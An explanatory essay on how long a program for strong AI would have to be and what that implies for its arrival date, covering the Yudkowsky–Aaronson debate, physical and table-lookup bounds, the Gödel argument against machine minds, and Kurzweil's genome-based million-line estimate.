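# How large a program strong AI needs, and what that says about when it will arrive

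## The question, and how Yudkowsky and Aaronson argued it in 2009

Strong AI is a machine that can learn or understand any intellectual task a person can. If it runs on a computer, it runs a program of some length. People judge how soon strong AI will arrive partly by how long they think that program must be and how hard they think it is to write or find. Even people who agree that some finite program would suffice give estimates ranging from a few years to thousands of years.

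Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson argued about this question in a video conversation in August 2009. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and Aaronson was an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. Bloggingheads.tv, a site for recorded two-person discussions, carried the conversation. Volunteers later transcribed it, as MIRI announced in *New Transcript* (2013). The transcript has the unfinished title *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*.

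Yudkowsky began with the claim that people would, in the not-too-distant future, build an AI smart enough to improve itself, and that it would go on improving until it far outstripped them. Aaronson could find no reason of principle against this. Machines smarter than people, building smarter machines in turn, were compatible with the laws of physics as he understood them. What he did not find obvious was "not-too-distant". Pressed for numbers, Yudkowsky said one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end, and Aaronson said a few thousand years. (Aaronson has since conceded, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), that he should have taken an early date more seriously.)

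Two people can agree about the physics and still differ a hundredfold about when strong AI will arrive, because "how hard is strong AI?" combines several questions: whether a program exists that would do it, how long that program is, and how much time people will need to produce it. The answers are largely independent. An eight-character password is only eight bytes long, but there are about 6.6 million billion possible ones, and someone trying a million a second would need about a century, on average, to find the right one. A program that prints a city's telephone directory is far longer, but a patient typist could produce it without any hard thinking. The length of a program is therefore a poor guide to the work needed to find it.

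### The terms

Some academic writers use "strong AI" only for programs that experience sentience or consciousness, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial general intelligence*. This is close to the usage of the philosopher John Searle, for whom strong AI meant a machine that really has a mind. The question of program size concerns ability alone, so a machine that could do a physicist's job and then learn a plumber's would count as strong AI whether or not it felt anything. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a 2007 book by the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the other common name, artificial general intelligence or AGI, which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested to him. Goertzel wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, which does only one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading medical scans.

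A codebase is the source code that people, or AI systems, write for a system, and engineers measure it in lines. A line of code takes up very roughly 25 bytes, or 200 bits, so a payroll system of 40,000 lines takes up one megabyte and a million lines take up 25 megabytes. Engineers measure labour in person-years. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so ten programmers working for three years put in thirty person-years.

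Description length, which mathematicians also call Kolmogorov complexity, is a stricter measure. It is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given thing. The first billion decimal digits of pi, at about 3.3 bits each, fill some 415 megabytes even when tightly packed. Yet a program of perhaps ten lines computes them all, so their description length is at most about 2,000 bits. A billion digits from rolls of a ten-sided die would look much the same, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves could print them. The choice of programming language shifts these figures by a fixed amount, which matters little for objects this big. Description length doesn't count the centuries of mathematics behind the formula for pi or the program's running time.

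A learning program acquires most of its abilities from data or experience. Someone who wants software to predict house prices can write the rules in: so much per square metre, so much off for each year of age. Or she can write only the form of the rule,

price = w₁ × area − w₂ × age + w₃,

and leave the three numbers open. The program then goes through ten thousand past sales and, after each one, nudges the numbers so that its prediction comes a little closer to what the buyer paid. The numbers are weights and the nudging is training. Neural networks, the learning programs behind most current AI, work on the same plan with millions or billions of weights, and the amount of arithmetic that training takes is the training compute.

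The code hardly needs to grow with the number of weights. Three billion weights at two bytes each take up six gigabytes, as much as 240 million lines of code, but a few hundred lines might have set them all. The weights aren't part of the codebase, which is only source code. So one person can say that strong AI needs a tiny program, counting only the code, and another can say that it needs a gigantic one, counting the weights too, and both can be right about the same machine.

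### "The Singularity Is Far"

Aaronson had explained his position a year before the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in his book *The Singularity Is Near* that people would merge with their machines around 2045. Aaronson listed five reasons for not spending his life on the subject, only two of which concern how hard AI is.

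The argument Aaronson ranked highest came from his own field, theoretical computer science. Researchers there can state a problem precisely and know exactly what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to reach one. Their best-known example is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer that can quickly check an answer to a problem can always quickly find one. Researchers who work on such problems learn to ask which easier question has to be solved first. Human-level AI had many easier questions in front of it, all unanswered, and Aaronson thought that nobody at such an early stage could say anything very useful about how far away it was.

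He had also tried to write an AI himself. At twelve he started a BASIC program that was meant to pass the Turing test by learning from experience, while obeying Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He wrote a good tokenizer (the part that splits the input into words) and a good user interface, but got stuck on the subroutine that had to understand the question and reply intelligently. Later, as a student at Cornell, he programmed for the university's robot football team and learned a great deal about making robots pass a ball. He thought AI was making plenty of exciting progress but had a long way to go before it recapitulated the last billion years of evolution. He saw no reason to think a science was failing if it wouldn't reach its final goal within our lifetimes. If he had to guess, he expected "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with possible black swans along the way.

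The rest of his list doesn't concern the program. He expected a sufficiently distant goal to turn out to be the wrong one, and he thought other people were already saying what was worth saying. He also found the Doomsday Argument somewhat persuasive. According to that argument, our place in the sequence of all humans suggests that the sequence probably won't continue for billions of years.

Even the two relevant reasons are about how hard the program is to find, not how long it is. The missing subroutine in the BASIC program might have been a thousand lines or a hundred million. A boy who didn't know what to write couldn't tell which, and it is not clear that professionals in 2008 could either.

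Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments under the post. Astronomers understand how hydrogen becomes a star, he wrote, so they can rule out a clever shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence that well. A problem feels hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, and he argued that Aaronson was mistaking that feeling for knowledge that AI was far away. Flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible a century before they arrived, and they still looked that way five years before. The argument is equally good against confident late dates and confident early ones. Yudkowsky seems to have seen that, since he allowed that there might be as much time as Aaronson thought.

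Aaronson disputed the history, saying that physicists in the 1930s had understood fairly quickly that a bomb was feasible but would require turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, cited a biography of Leo Szilard as evidence that most physicists still thought nuclear chain reactions impossible as late as 1939. But Aaronson suspected that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed over Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He did not think AI had a key, and it looked to him more like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors to more little keys.

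William Newman, also in the comments, estimated how complicated a computer system would have to be to learn about as well as a baby's brain, given some $20 million of custom hardware. Going by rough guesses at the number of genes that control the layout of a real baby's brain, he judged the design no more complicated than that of Unix, the operating system, or the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Designs like those need more than one key idea and a lot of tedious adjustment. Useful versions still shipped within about a decade of the hardware becoming affordable, and he expected the same lag for AI. Newman thus gave separate answers about the program's length and the time needed to produce it, which neither Yudkowsky nor Aaronson did. His answer about time is the weaker of the two, because it rests on projects whose designers knew fairly well what they were trying to build. He also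 named exceptions himself, including the mathematics of stable orbits, which took centuries to arrive after people first had a use for it.

Vassar objected to the word "slog". He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady, decade-by-decade progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia of it. This is a fair objection to the upper end of Aaronson's guess, although organised science is too young to provide much evidence either way.

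The economist Robin Hanson replied on his own blog in *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008). He granted that hand-coded AI looked "damn hard and far off", but he was concerned with whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run the copy on a computer. He thought this likely within half a century or so. Emulation shows why a program's size should be kept separate from the difficulty of discovering it. The file would be enormous, but nobody would have to discover how intelligence works, because the engineers would be copying a brain that evolution had already produced. On the objection that we know too little, Hanson replied that study can reduce our ignorance, and that most academics had not tried because they found the subject too silly.

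### Decades against millennia

When the two men talked on video the following year, most of their argument about AI was over whether it was thousands of years away. Yudkowsky asked whether Aaronson really believed that AI would take another four to six times as long as the time since Galileo, and Aaronson said he did. Yudkowsky objected that nobody has ever seen a thousand years of science, so nobody knows how much it can do in that time.

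Asked for his reasons, Aaronson pointed to the record of the previous fifty years. In the 1960s, so the story goes, researchers had considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate. Since then, he said, they had learned that builders of intelligent machines are, in some sense, competing with a billion years of evolution. This too is evidence about how hard it is to find the right program. The summer-project story shows that experts once underestimated the work by a very large factor, but it leaves open how long a working vision program would be. The billion years are the time taken by one particular search, which had no foresight and produced much besides intelligence. When Aaronson remarked that even the simplest organisms were probably more impressive at the cellular level than the best AIs, Yudkowsky answered that evolution had been optimizing cells for a quite different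 length of time than brains.

Aaronson did not hold firmly to his figure. He explained that "a few thousand years" meant his uncertainty was in the exponent, so it could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Taken literally, this suggests giving each factor of ten equal probability, which is called a log-uniform distribution. If the distribution runs from 10 to 10,000 years, a third of the probability falls between 10 and 100 years, which is Yudkowsky's whole range. Aaronson gave that period much less than a third, and a little later he described himself as undecided between 10³ and 10⁴ years, which excludes it altogether. To justify excluding it, he needed a positive belief that the problem is very hard, beyond mere ignorance of the answer. Yudkowsky had accused him of assuming this the year before.

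Yudkowsky's own conclusion from the logarithmic prior was that we should expect AI to take about as long again as it has taken already. His reasoning also assumes that we are equally likely to be asking at any moment between the start of AI research and the arrival of strong AI. Let T be the length of that whole span, and t the part that has gone by. Equal weight for each factor of ten makes the prior density of T proportional to 1/T, and the extra assumption makes the likelihood of finding ourselves at t also 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/T² for T larger than t, so the probability that the whole span exceeds some length x is t/x, which is one half when x = 2t. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, t was 53 years in 2009, so the rule gives even odds of arrival by 2062 and about a 5 percent chance of a wait of more than a thousand years.

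The rule is fragile. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that if AI did take another fifty years, someone using the rule two days before it arrived would still predict a wait of another hundred. Aaronson objected that a uniform distribution over all exponents does not exist, since its total is infinite, and Yudkowsky agreed that the prior was improper. The result also depends on the choice of starting date. Vassar had allowed in 2008 that one might trace the field back to Pascal, whose calculating machine dates from 1642, and starting there raises the expected wait from 53 years to 367.

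Neither man thought that a lack of computing power was the main obstacle. Yudkowsky called AI by and large a question of software, and he asked what it would mean for AI to be 5,000 years away. Would people have moon-sized, superconducting quantum computers and still no human-level intelligence to run on them? Aaronson found that plausible. He was prepared to believe that people with almost unlimited hardware might still fail for millennia to find the program. Both agreed in passing that quantum computers would speed up AI's basic tasks only modestly.

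Yudkowsky then suggested that implementing intelligence felt extremely hard to Aaronson, and that when asked how long it would take, Aaronson picked a length of time that sounded equally impressive. Aaronson said that this was basically correct. He was willing to reason with probabilities in limited domains where he understood which possibilities were in play, but he said the arrival of superintelligence was not such a domain. He had named a number because he liked to play games. Yudkowsky had therefore spent some time arguing against a number that Aaronson had used to express bafflement rather than to make a forecast.

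The shorter estimate received less scrutiny. Aaronson asked where Yudkowsky's own figure came from, but dropped the question as perhaps too glib. Yudkowsky did offer two grounds for it: the as-long-again rule, and the remark that after 65 years of serious computing it would be odd for a species to assume that a hundred times as much work remained. Both are arguments from elapsed time that would apply equally to nuclear fusion, and neither uses any fact about what an intelligent program has to contain.

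### A key, or a million keys

The discussion turned to the program itself when Aaronson brought up a fable from Yudkowsky's blog posts, in which nine people in a basement do some mathematics that suddenly produces a superintelligence. Aaronson said that if AI came about that way, he had no intuition that ruled it out within twenty years, but he presumed that it would not. He saw most technological change as a global effort, with the Manhattan Project as a rare exception, and he expected plenty of warning from ant-level AI, then frog-level AI, then a whole series of later stages.

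Yudkowsky and Aaronson should have discussed this concession further, because it cuts Aaronson's estimate from a few thousand years to possibly twenty on a single assumption about what the solution is like. In the fable, nine people write the program, so it must be fairly short, and a small group must be able to find the right idea. If the solution instead takes Aaronson's million little keys, a small group couldn't find them all, but the program could still be short, because each key is a discovery, and a discovery that took a decade may add only one line of code. A short program could therefore take a thousand years of research to find, and a large company could write a vast program on schedule if no single part of it were hard.

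Yudkowsky did not pursue the point about the basement and responded to the one about ants. He thought AI was already past the ant and heading for the frog. It could not duplicate everything an ant does, but it could do many things that ants cannot. "Gosh, how do you judge such things?" Aaronson asked, and Yudkowsky laughed and said he didn't know. They therefore had no agreed scale for the warning signs that Aaronson was counting on. Aaronson offered a concrete test soon afterwards, in the comments under his post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009). When a reader asked what human intelligence could do that computers could not do yet and were unlikely to do in the next twenty years, he replied, "Write your comment".

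Neither man said during the conversation how many lines or bits the program would take. Kolmogorov complexity came up only once, in the second half, which was about quantum mechanics. In the readers' comments, the programmer Bram Cohen suspected that understanding an ant means understanding a very long list of clever heuristics, with few deep general concepts behind them. In his own engineering work, a generalized system had never been the right answer, and what worked was always a set of highly specific techniques that he had tuned by hand. If minds are like that, the codebase is long, and a learning program helps only if it can collect the heuristics by itself. Cohen also guessed that the gap between a frog's brain and a human's is not all that large compared with the gap between an ant's and a frog's. If so, most of the heuristics would be for abilities well below what people usually call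 intelligence.

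## Why a finite program is enough in principle

Yudkowsky and Aaronson argued about when strong AI would arrive, but they agreed that some program could produce it. The usual argument for this comes from physics. A human brain has general intelligence, and it is a physical object of limited size and energy. Physicists have good reason to believe that such an object has only finitely many distinguishable states, so a finite number of bits can describe it completely. If a computer can also compute how one state leads to the next, then a program containing the laws of physics and a description of one brain will behave as that brain would have.

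### How much information a brain can hold

Jacob Bekenstein, a physicist who worked on black holes, found an upper limit on the information that any region of space can contain. In bits, and in the form that *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* (2014) gives, the limit is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2).

R is the radius of a sphere around the region, E is all the energy inside it (including the mc² of its mass), ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. An average brain has a mass of 1.5 kilograms and would make a ball with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. These numbers give a limit of about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, the figure in an archived version of Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound*.

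A real brain holds far less information than this. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* cites an estimate by Schiffer and Bekenstein that the formula overstates capacity by at least a factor of 100. Ordinary thermodynamics gives a much lower limit, since the entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water at body temperature corresponds to only about 6 × 10²⁶ bits. Most of that entropy comes from the random motion of molecules, which probably doesn't affect thought. *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* gives a very loose lower bound of perhaps 10¹⁶ bits, if what matters is the state of the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and each one takes 1,000 bits to describe.

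The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated only how much people remember. He found that they retain about two bits a second, whether the material is visual, verbal or musical. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* puts the lifetime total at somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. This figure leaves out the machinery that does the remembering and thinking, so it is not an estimate of the program's length.

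A brain also reacts to sensory input, so a description of its behaviour over a lifetime has to include that input, but this adds little to the description's length. The Caltech biologist Markus Meister spoke of a trillion bits coming in through the senses, according to Technology Networks. Even a trillion bits every second for eighty years makes only about 2.5 × 10²¹ bits. Light and sound vary continuously, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that rounding them off finely enough would make no difference to the brain or to behaviour.

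The simulation doesn't have to be exact either. Small errors in a simulated brain would probably grow until the copy said something the original would not have. But the original would also have said something different after a bad night's sleep, and been no less intelligent. A program for strong AI needs only enough accuracy to behave as some capable person might.

The assumption that physics is computable matters mainly for the program's length. Even if it were false, a program could still exist, because with finitely many states and possible inputs, one could in principle list what follows each combination and have the program look it up. But the list would need a row for every state, and the number of rows would have nearly 10⁴² digits. If physics is computable, the program can work out the next state from the laws, so it has to store only the laws and the present state.

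### A table of every conversation

A record of what one person does in a lifetime could be quite small. Meister's team estimated that conscious human thought runs at about 10 bits a second, or about three gigabytes over eighty years. But that record would include only the person's replies to remarks people actually made. A machine that could only look up stored replies would also need one for every remark that anyone might have made instead.

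Block described such a machine. It has to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Two parties can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so Block imagined a large and clever team listing every one in which one side's messages are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thought this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" but would pass the test.

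The list is enormous. Block started from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and assumed, arbitrarily, as he admitted, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour of conversation takes about 100 sentences, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A smaller version stores a tree with a single reply to each remark by the judge. The tree branches only at the judge's fifty sentences, which gives 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Aaronson (2011) writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that cosmology suggests a limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process. At 50 bits per stored sentence, a tree of that size could answer only the judge's first eight remarks.

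The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He allowed the judge up to 85 words, mostly from the 10,000 most common, and got about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (the Planck length is far smaller than any known particle), so even the replies to the judge's opening remark would not fit in it. A table for fifty exchanges would need about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries (McDermott printed 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but 367 × 50 is 18,350).

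None of this troubled Block, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence and needed only a logical possibility. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, which would let the tapes fit inside a head, but Bekenstein's limit, if correct, rules that out. The table also would not save anyone the work of producing intelligence, because the team has to think up every reply in advance.

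### Compactness and speed

Aaronson used the table to argue that computability theory cannot show that machines are unable to pass the Turing test. Suppose that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. All possible exchanges up to that length fit in a finite table, and a computer can look up its replies there. A program that passes therefore exists, and computability theory is concerned only with whether one exists. Anyone who wants to show that machines cannot pass has to argue that every program that could pass would be too big or too slow.

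Computer scientists judge this by how the cost of a task grows with its size n. They usually call a program efficient if the cost grows like n, n² or some other fixed power of n, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The table is exponential in size, since on Block's figures each further remark by the judge multiplies it by 10¹⁵. In return it does almost no computing. Other programs are short but hopelessly slow. A few dozen lines can find a proof of any provable mathematical statement by checking every possible string of bits in turn, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, and Aaronson points out that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before a computer can check them all. (Universal agents such as AIXI, which have very short mathematical definitions but need unlimited computing, are an extreme case.)

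McDermott gives an example of how a program can be smaller than the table. In it, the judge types that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table needs one complete copy of the rest of the conversation for Pradeep, another for Michio, and so on through every possible name. A program that stores the name in a single slot needs only one copy. McDermott doubted that a few such devices would shrink a table of this size much. Anyone who wanted to shrink it enough would have to work out how to represent knowledge and how people navigate through a conversation, and would therefore be doing AI research.

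Very short programs can fool people for a while. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist was two hundred lines of BASIC and worked mostly by spotting keywords such as "father", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. McDermott suspected that people extrapolate from such programs and assume that one ten times as long could fool an interviewer for ten times as long. He saw no basis for that assumption, and the Pradeep example suggests that a longer script still could not keep track of what the conversation is about.

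Aaronson speculated that nothing much better than the table exists, so that any program that passed the Turing test would need time, memory or program length that grew exponentially with the length of the test. He knew of no compelling evidence for this. He also saw little hope of proving it even if it were true, since mathematicians cannot yet prove that P differs from NP. The obvious evidence against it is the brain, which manages long conversations with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. But the brain counts as evidence only if computers can simulate neurons efficiently, which someone who accepted the speculation would deny.

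Block gave a reason to think they can, although he was arguing for something else. He imagined a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and so types whatever you would have typed. Simulating a year takes roughly 9,000 times as much computation as simulating an hour, but the program stays the same length because it solves the same equations over and over. Block assumed Newtonian mechanics for convenience and acknowledged that the calculation might be physically impossible. He also mentioned a version that simulates neurons instead of particles, which he thought was closer to feasible.

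A description of a brain that used all 2.6 × 10⁴² bits would still be far too big for all the world's computers together to store. The argument from physics therefore puts an upper limit on the program's length that is too high to be useful, and it doesn't show how to find a shorter program. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find, in which case people might never be able to write it.

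### What the Chinese Room is about

John Searle's Chinese Room is often raised as an objection to strong AI, by which Searle means a program that understands. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass him notes in Chinese, he follows the rules to compose replies, and he seems fluent to those outside. Searle concluded that a program can produce the right answers without any understanding. He has said that if his best friend turned out to be controlled by a microchip, he would regard the friend as never having been a person. His argument assumes that the program works, so someone can agree with him and still expect machines that do any intellectual job a person can.

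Some arguments about whether a program understands depend on its size. Aaronson reports that many critics replied that Searle's story encourages us to picture something as simple as the giant table. They said a compact, fast program must contain representations of concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, because nothing else would explain its compactness. Aaronson found this reply extremely interesting but was reluctant to take a position. McDermott argued that even the table might count as intelligent, since an automatic procedure could in principle have produced it from a working model of a mind.

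### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose, in two later books, argued that human mathematicians can do something no program can.

Their argument concerns formal systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines as sets of axioms together with rules for deriving new theorems from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic, a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

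1. Suppose that a program can match everything human mathematicians are able to establish. The statements it would ever put forward as proved are the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. Mathematicians reason soundly, so F is consistent, and they can see that it is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
4. Mathematicians can see that this statement is true, because they can see that F is consistent.
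5. So mathematicians can establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument's weak point is the claim that mathematicians can see that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, a mathematician would have to know that a complete specification of her own mathematical ability contains no contradiction, and nobody knows that people are consistent reasoners. Bertrand Russell, for example, found a contradiction in the formal system that Gottlob Frege had built as a foundation for arithmetic. Aaronson notes that Gödel's theorem is no longer relevant if we allow computers the occasional mistakes that we allow people. Alan Turing had already suggested avoiding the problem by giving up consistency, according to *Incompleteness for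 stably computable formal systems* (2022).

*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes a related reply by dividing mathematicians' work into choosing assumptions and proving things from them. Gödel's theorem applies to the proving. People choose their assumptions fallibly, and the theorem does not prevent a machine from doing the same.

Penrose answered his critics in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded that mathematicians do not find the truth by a method they can know to be sound. They could still be using a method that is too complicated for anyone to check, or one that is not quite sound. Penrose tried to rule this out by insisting that the procedures available to mathematicians ought all to be knowable, which is a lot to ask given how little access people have to the workings of their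 own brains. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers identified a second argument in Penrose's book, which most readers had ignored and which he thought more interesting. In this argument, the mathematician supposes that she herself is the formal system F, so she doesn't need to inspect F to judge whether it is sound, but she still has to be certain that she is sound herself.

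Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, even for people. He believed the first, but Lucas and Penrose claimed to have proved it. Most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by their proof, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), though they disagree about where the mistake lies. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) even denies that machines have the supposed limitation, claiming that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. The objection that humans are fallible does not depend on that claim.

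### The physics that Penrose needs

In the summary of his Oxford talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose maintains that the conscious brain is the product of physical laws. He therefore has to say that no computer can simulate those laws. He wants the brain to solve problems that no algorithm can solve. Aaronson explains in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that calling the brain a quantum computer, as people often take Penrose to do, would be much too weak a claim for this purpose. Penrose looks for the ability to solve such problems in the collapse of quantum states, when a system with several possible outcomes settles on one, and he expects a future quantum theory of gravity to govern that collapse.

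For Penrose to be right, that theory would have to contain a law that no program could approximate closely enough. The law would have to affect which neurons fire in warm living tissue. Its effects could not be merely random, because a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate them. Evolution would also have to have harnessed those effects to help people recognize mathematical truths. No established physical theory contains such a law, and Penrose's main reason for expecting one is the argument from Gödel's theorem.

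Even Penrose's uncomputable physics would not rule out Block's table, because a finite conversation about mathematics has a finite number of possible replies. Penrose replied to this point in *Shadows of the Mind* that a computer might give the right answers by chance, against enormous odds, without any understanding. Aaronson found this unsatisfying because Lucas and Penrose had promised a task that people can do and machines can't, and Penrose was now asking what goes on inside the machine. Aaronson thought Penrose should have argued that the table works but that nothing much smaller does. The uncomputable physics would then be a reason to believe that the brain has no compact simulation.

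Strong AI might be possible even so. A commenter in the forum thread *Scott Aaronson takes down Roger Penrose’s nonsense* observed that, on Penrose's view, a machine with access to the same uncomputable physics as a human brain could have the same capabilities. Its builders would need a new kind of hardware as well as a program.

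## What the human genome implies about program size

A brain grows from a fertilized egg whose DNA holds fewer than 10¹⁰ bits, which suggests a much lower limit on the program's length than the 10⁴² bits that physics allows. Ray Kurzweil argued from this that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain looks. He thought a program to match it might need only about a million lines of code.

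### Kurzweil's million lines

Kurzweil presented the calculation at a conference, the Singularity Summit, in August 2010, and he used the argument again the next year in a dispute with Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quoted a press report that gives the steps:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so takes two bits, which makes 6 billion bits.
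2. That is about 800 million bytes (750 million, to be exact).
3. The genome repeats itself a great deal, and lossless compression brings it down to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that is for the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. At 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code.

According to the same report, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough.

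The first two steps are sound. The report gives no reason for the halving in step 4, but the true figure can be at most twice as large, because the brain cannot use more than the whole genome. Step 5 mistakenly compares compressed data with ordinary source code, which is full of repeated names, keywords and spaces. A good compressor shrinks source code to perhaps a fifth of its size, so 25 million bytes of fully compressed information would correspond to roughly five million lines.

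Step 3 is the doubtful one, and Kurzweil's own figure for it has changed. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) puts the genome that specifies the brain at "only twelve million bytes". (The printed text gives the uncompressed size as eight hundred billion bytes, evidently a misprint for eight hundred million.) Eight years later he estimated 25 million bytes for the brain and 50 million for the whole genome.

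### Can anyone compress a genome to 50 million bytes?

The best compression programs designed for DNA reduce the human genome to a size eleven or twelve times Kurzweil's figure. They predict each letter from the letters before it and store only what they failed to predict. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) combined many such predictors with a small neural network and reduced a human genome to 561 megabytes. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) reports a best result of 1.56 bits per byte on a file of 3.1 billion letters, or about 605 megabytes. Packing four letters into each byte would take 775 megabytes, so the best compressors save roughly a fifth.

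Kurzweil was right that the genome contains an enormous amount of repetition. But most of the copies are old, and each has collected its own mutations since. If a compressor already has one sequence and must describe a copy that differs from it in a fraction p of its letters, the cost per letter is about

h₂(p) + p log₂ 3 bits, where h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A copy that differs from its original in one letter out of ten takes 0.63 bits per letter to store, compared with 2 bits for a letter stored from scratch. If half the genome consisted of such copies and a compressor found every one, the compressed genome would still take up more than 500 megabytes.

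A human genome can be compressed much further if the program that unpacks it already has another human genome to refer to. Silva and colleagues mention that a genome can shrink to 4 megabytes this way, and Szewczyk and Rahmann compressed the genome assemblies of two people to a total of 35.6 megabytes. These sizes measure how much one person's DNA differs from another's, so they don't show how much information it takes to specify a human being.

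A compressor can only put an upper limit on the genome's description length. A better one might compress the genome further, but it is unlikely to make the result ten times smaller, because random mutations have no pattern to exploit.

A better defence of Kurzweil's figure is that most of the letters probably don't matter. Biologists estimate how many do by comparing species. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so sequences where mutations do harm stay similar over tens of millions of years. Biologists call these sequences constrained. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome*, published in the year of Kurzweil's talk, compared the human genome with those of 33 other mammals and found 215 million constrained letters, about 7 percent of the total. At two bits each, they take up 54 megabytes. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) found a slightly higher share in *8.2%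 of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. A later comparison of 240 mammals, summarized by Ponting (2023) in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, raised the estimate to at least 332 million letters, or 83 megabytes. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* compared only primates and counted 157 million letters in constrained elements, or 39 megabytes.

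So 50 million bytes is a reasonable estimate of the part of the genome that matters, even though lossless compression does not produce it. Nobody could recover the original genome after dropping the rest, but a program needs only a genome that works, and it could fill the unconstrained stretches with arbitrary letters. It would also have to record where the constrained pieces go. The 2010 comparison found 1.35 million of them, and storing each one's start and length would add about four megabytes.

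The constrained share could understate how much of the genome matters, since a function that arose recently in the human line leaves little trace in a comparison across mammals. Rands and colleagues found that constrained sequence outside protein-coding genes turns over quickly. The share could also overstate the amount of information, because a position that tolerates some letters but not others carries less than two bits. The method counts letters whether or not anyone knows what they do. The comparison of 240 mammals identified 101 million individual constrained letters, and Ponting notes that half of them lie outside the protein-coding sequence and have no known function.

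The table takes each figure through Kurzweil's last two steps. The final column allows for the fact that source code compresses about fivefold.

| What is counted | Size | Half, at 25 bytes a line | Half, allowing for compressible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters constrained across primates | 39 MB | 0.8 million lines | 4 million lines |
| Kurzweil's compressed genome | 50 MB | 1 million lines | 5 million lines |
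| Letters constrained across 240 mammals (Ponting) | 83 MB | 1.7 million lines | 8 million lines |
| Whole genome, losslessly compressed (Silva and colleagues) | 561 MB | 11 million lines | 56 million lines |

### The quarrel with Myers

Myers called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false" and had little interest in the compression step. In his view, the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that controls when cells use them, not a design for the brain. The brain develops as billions of cells react to one another and to their surroundings. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote, and he regarded the organism's development as the program.

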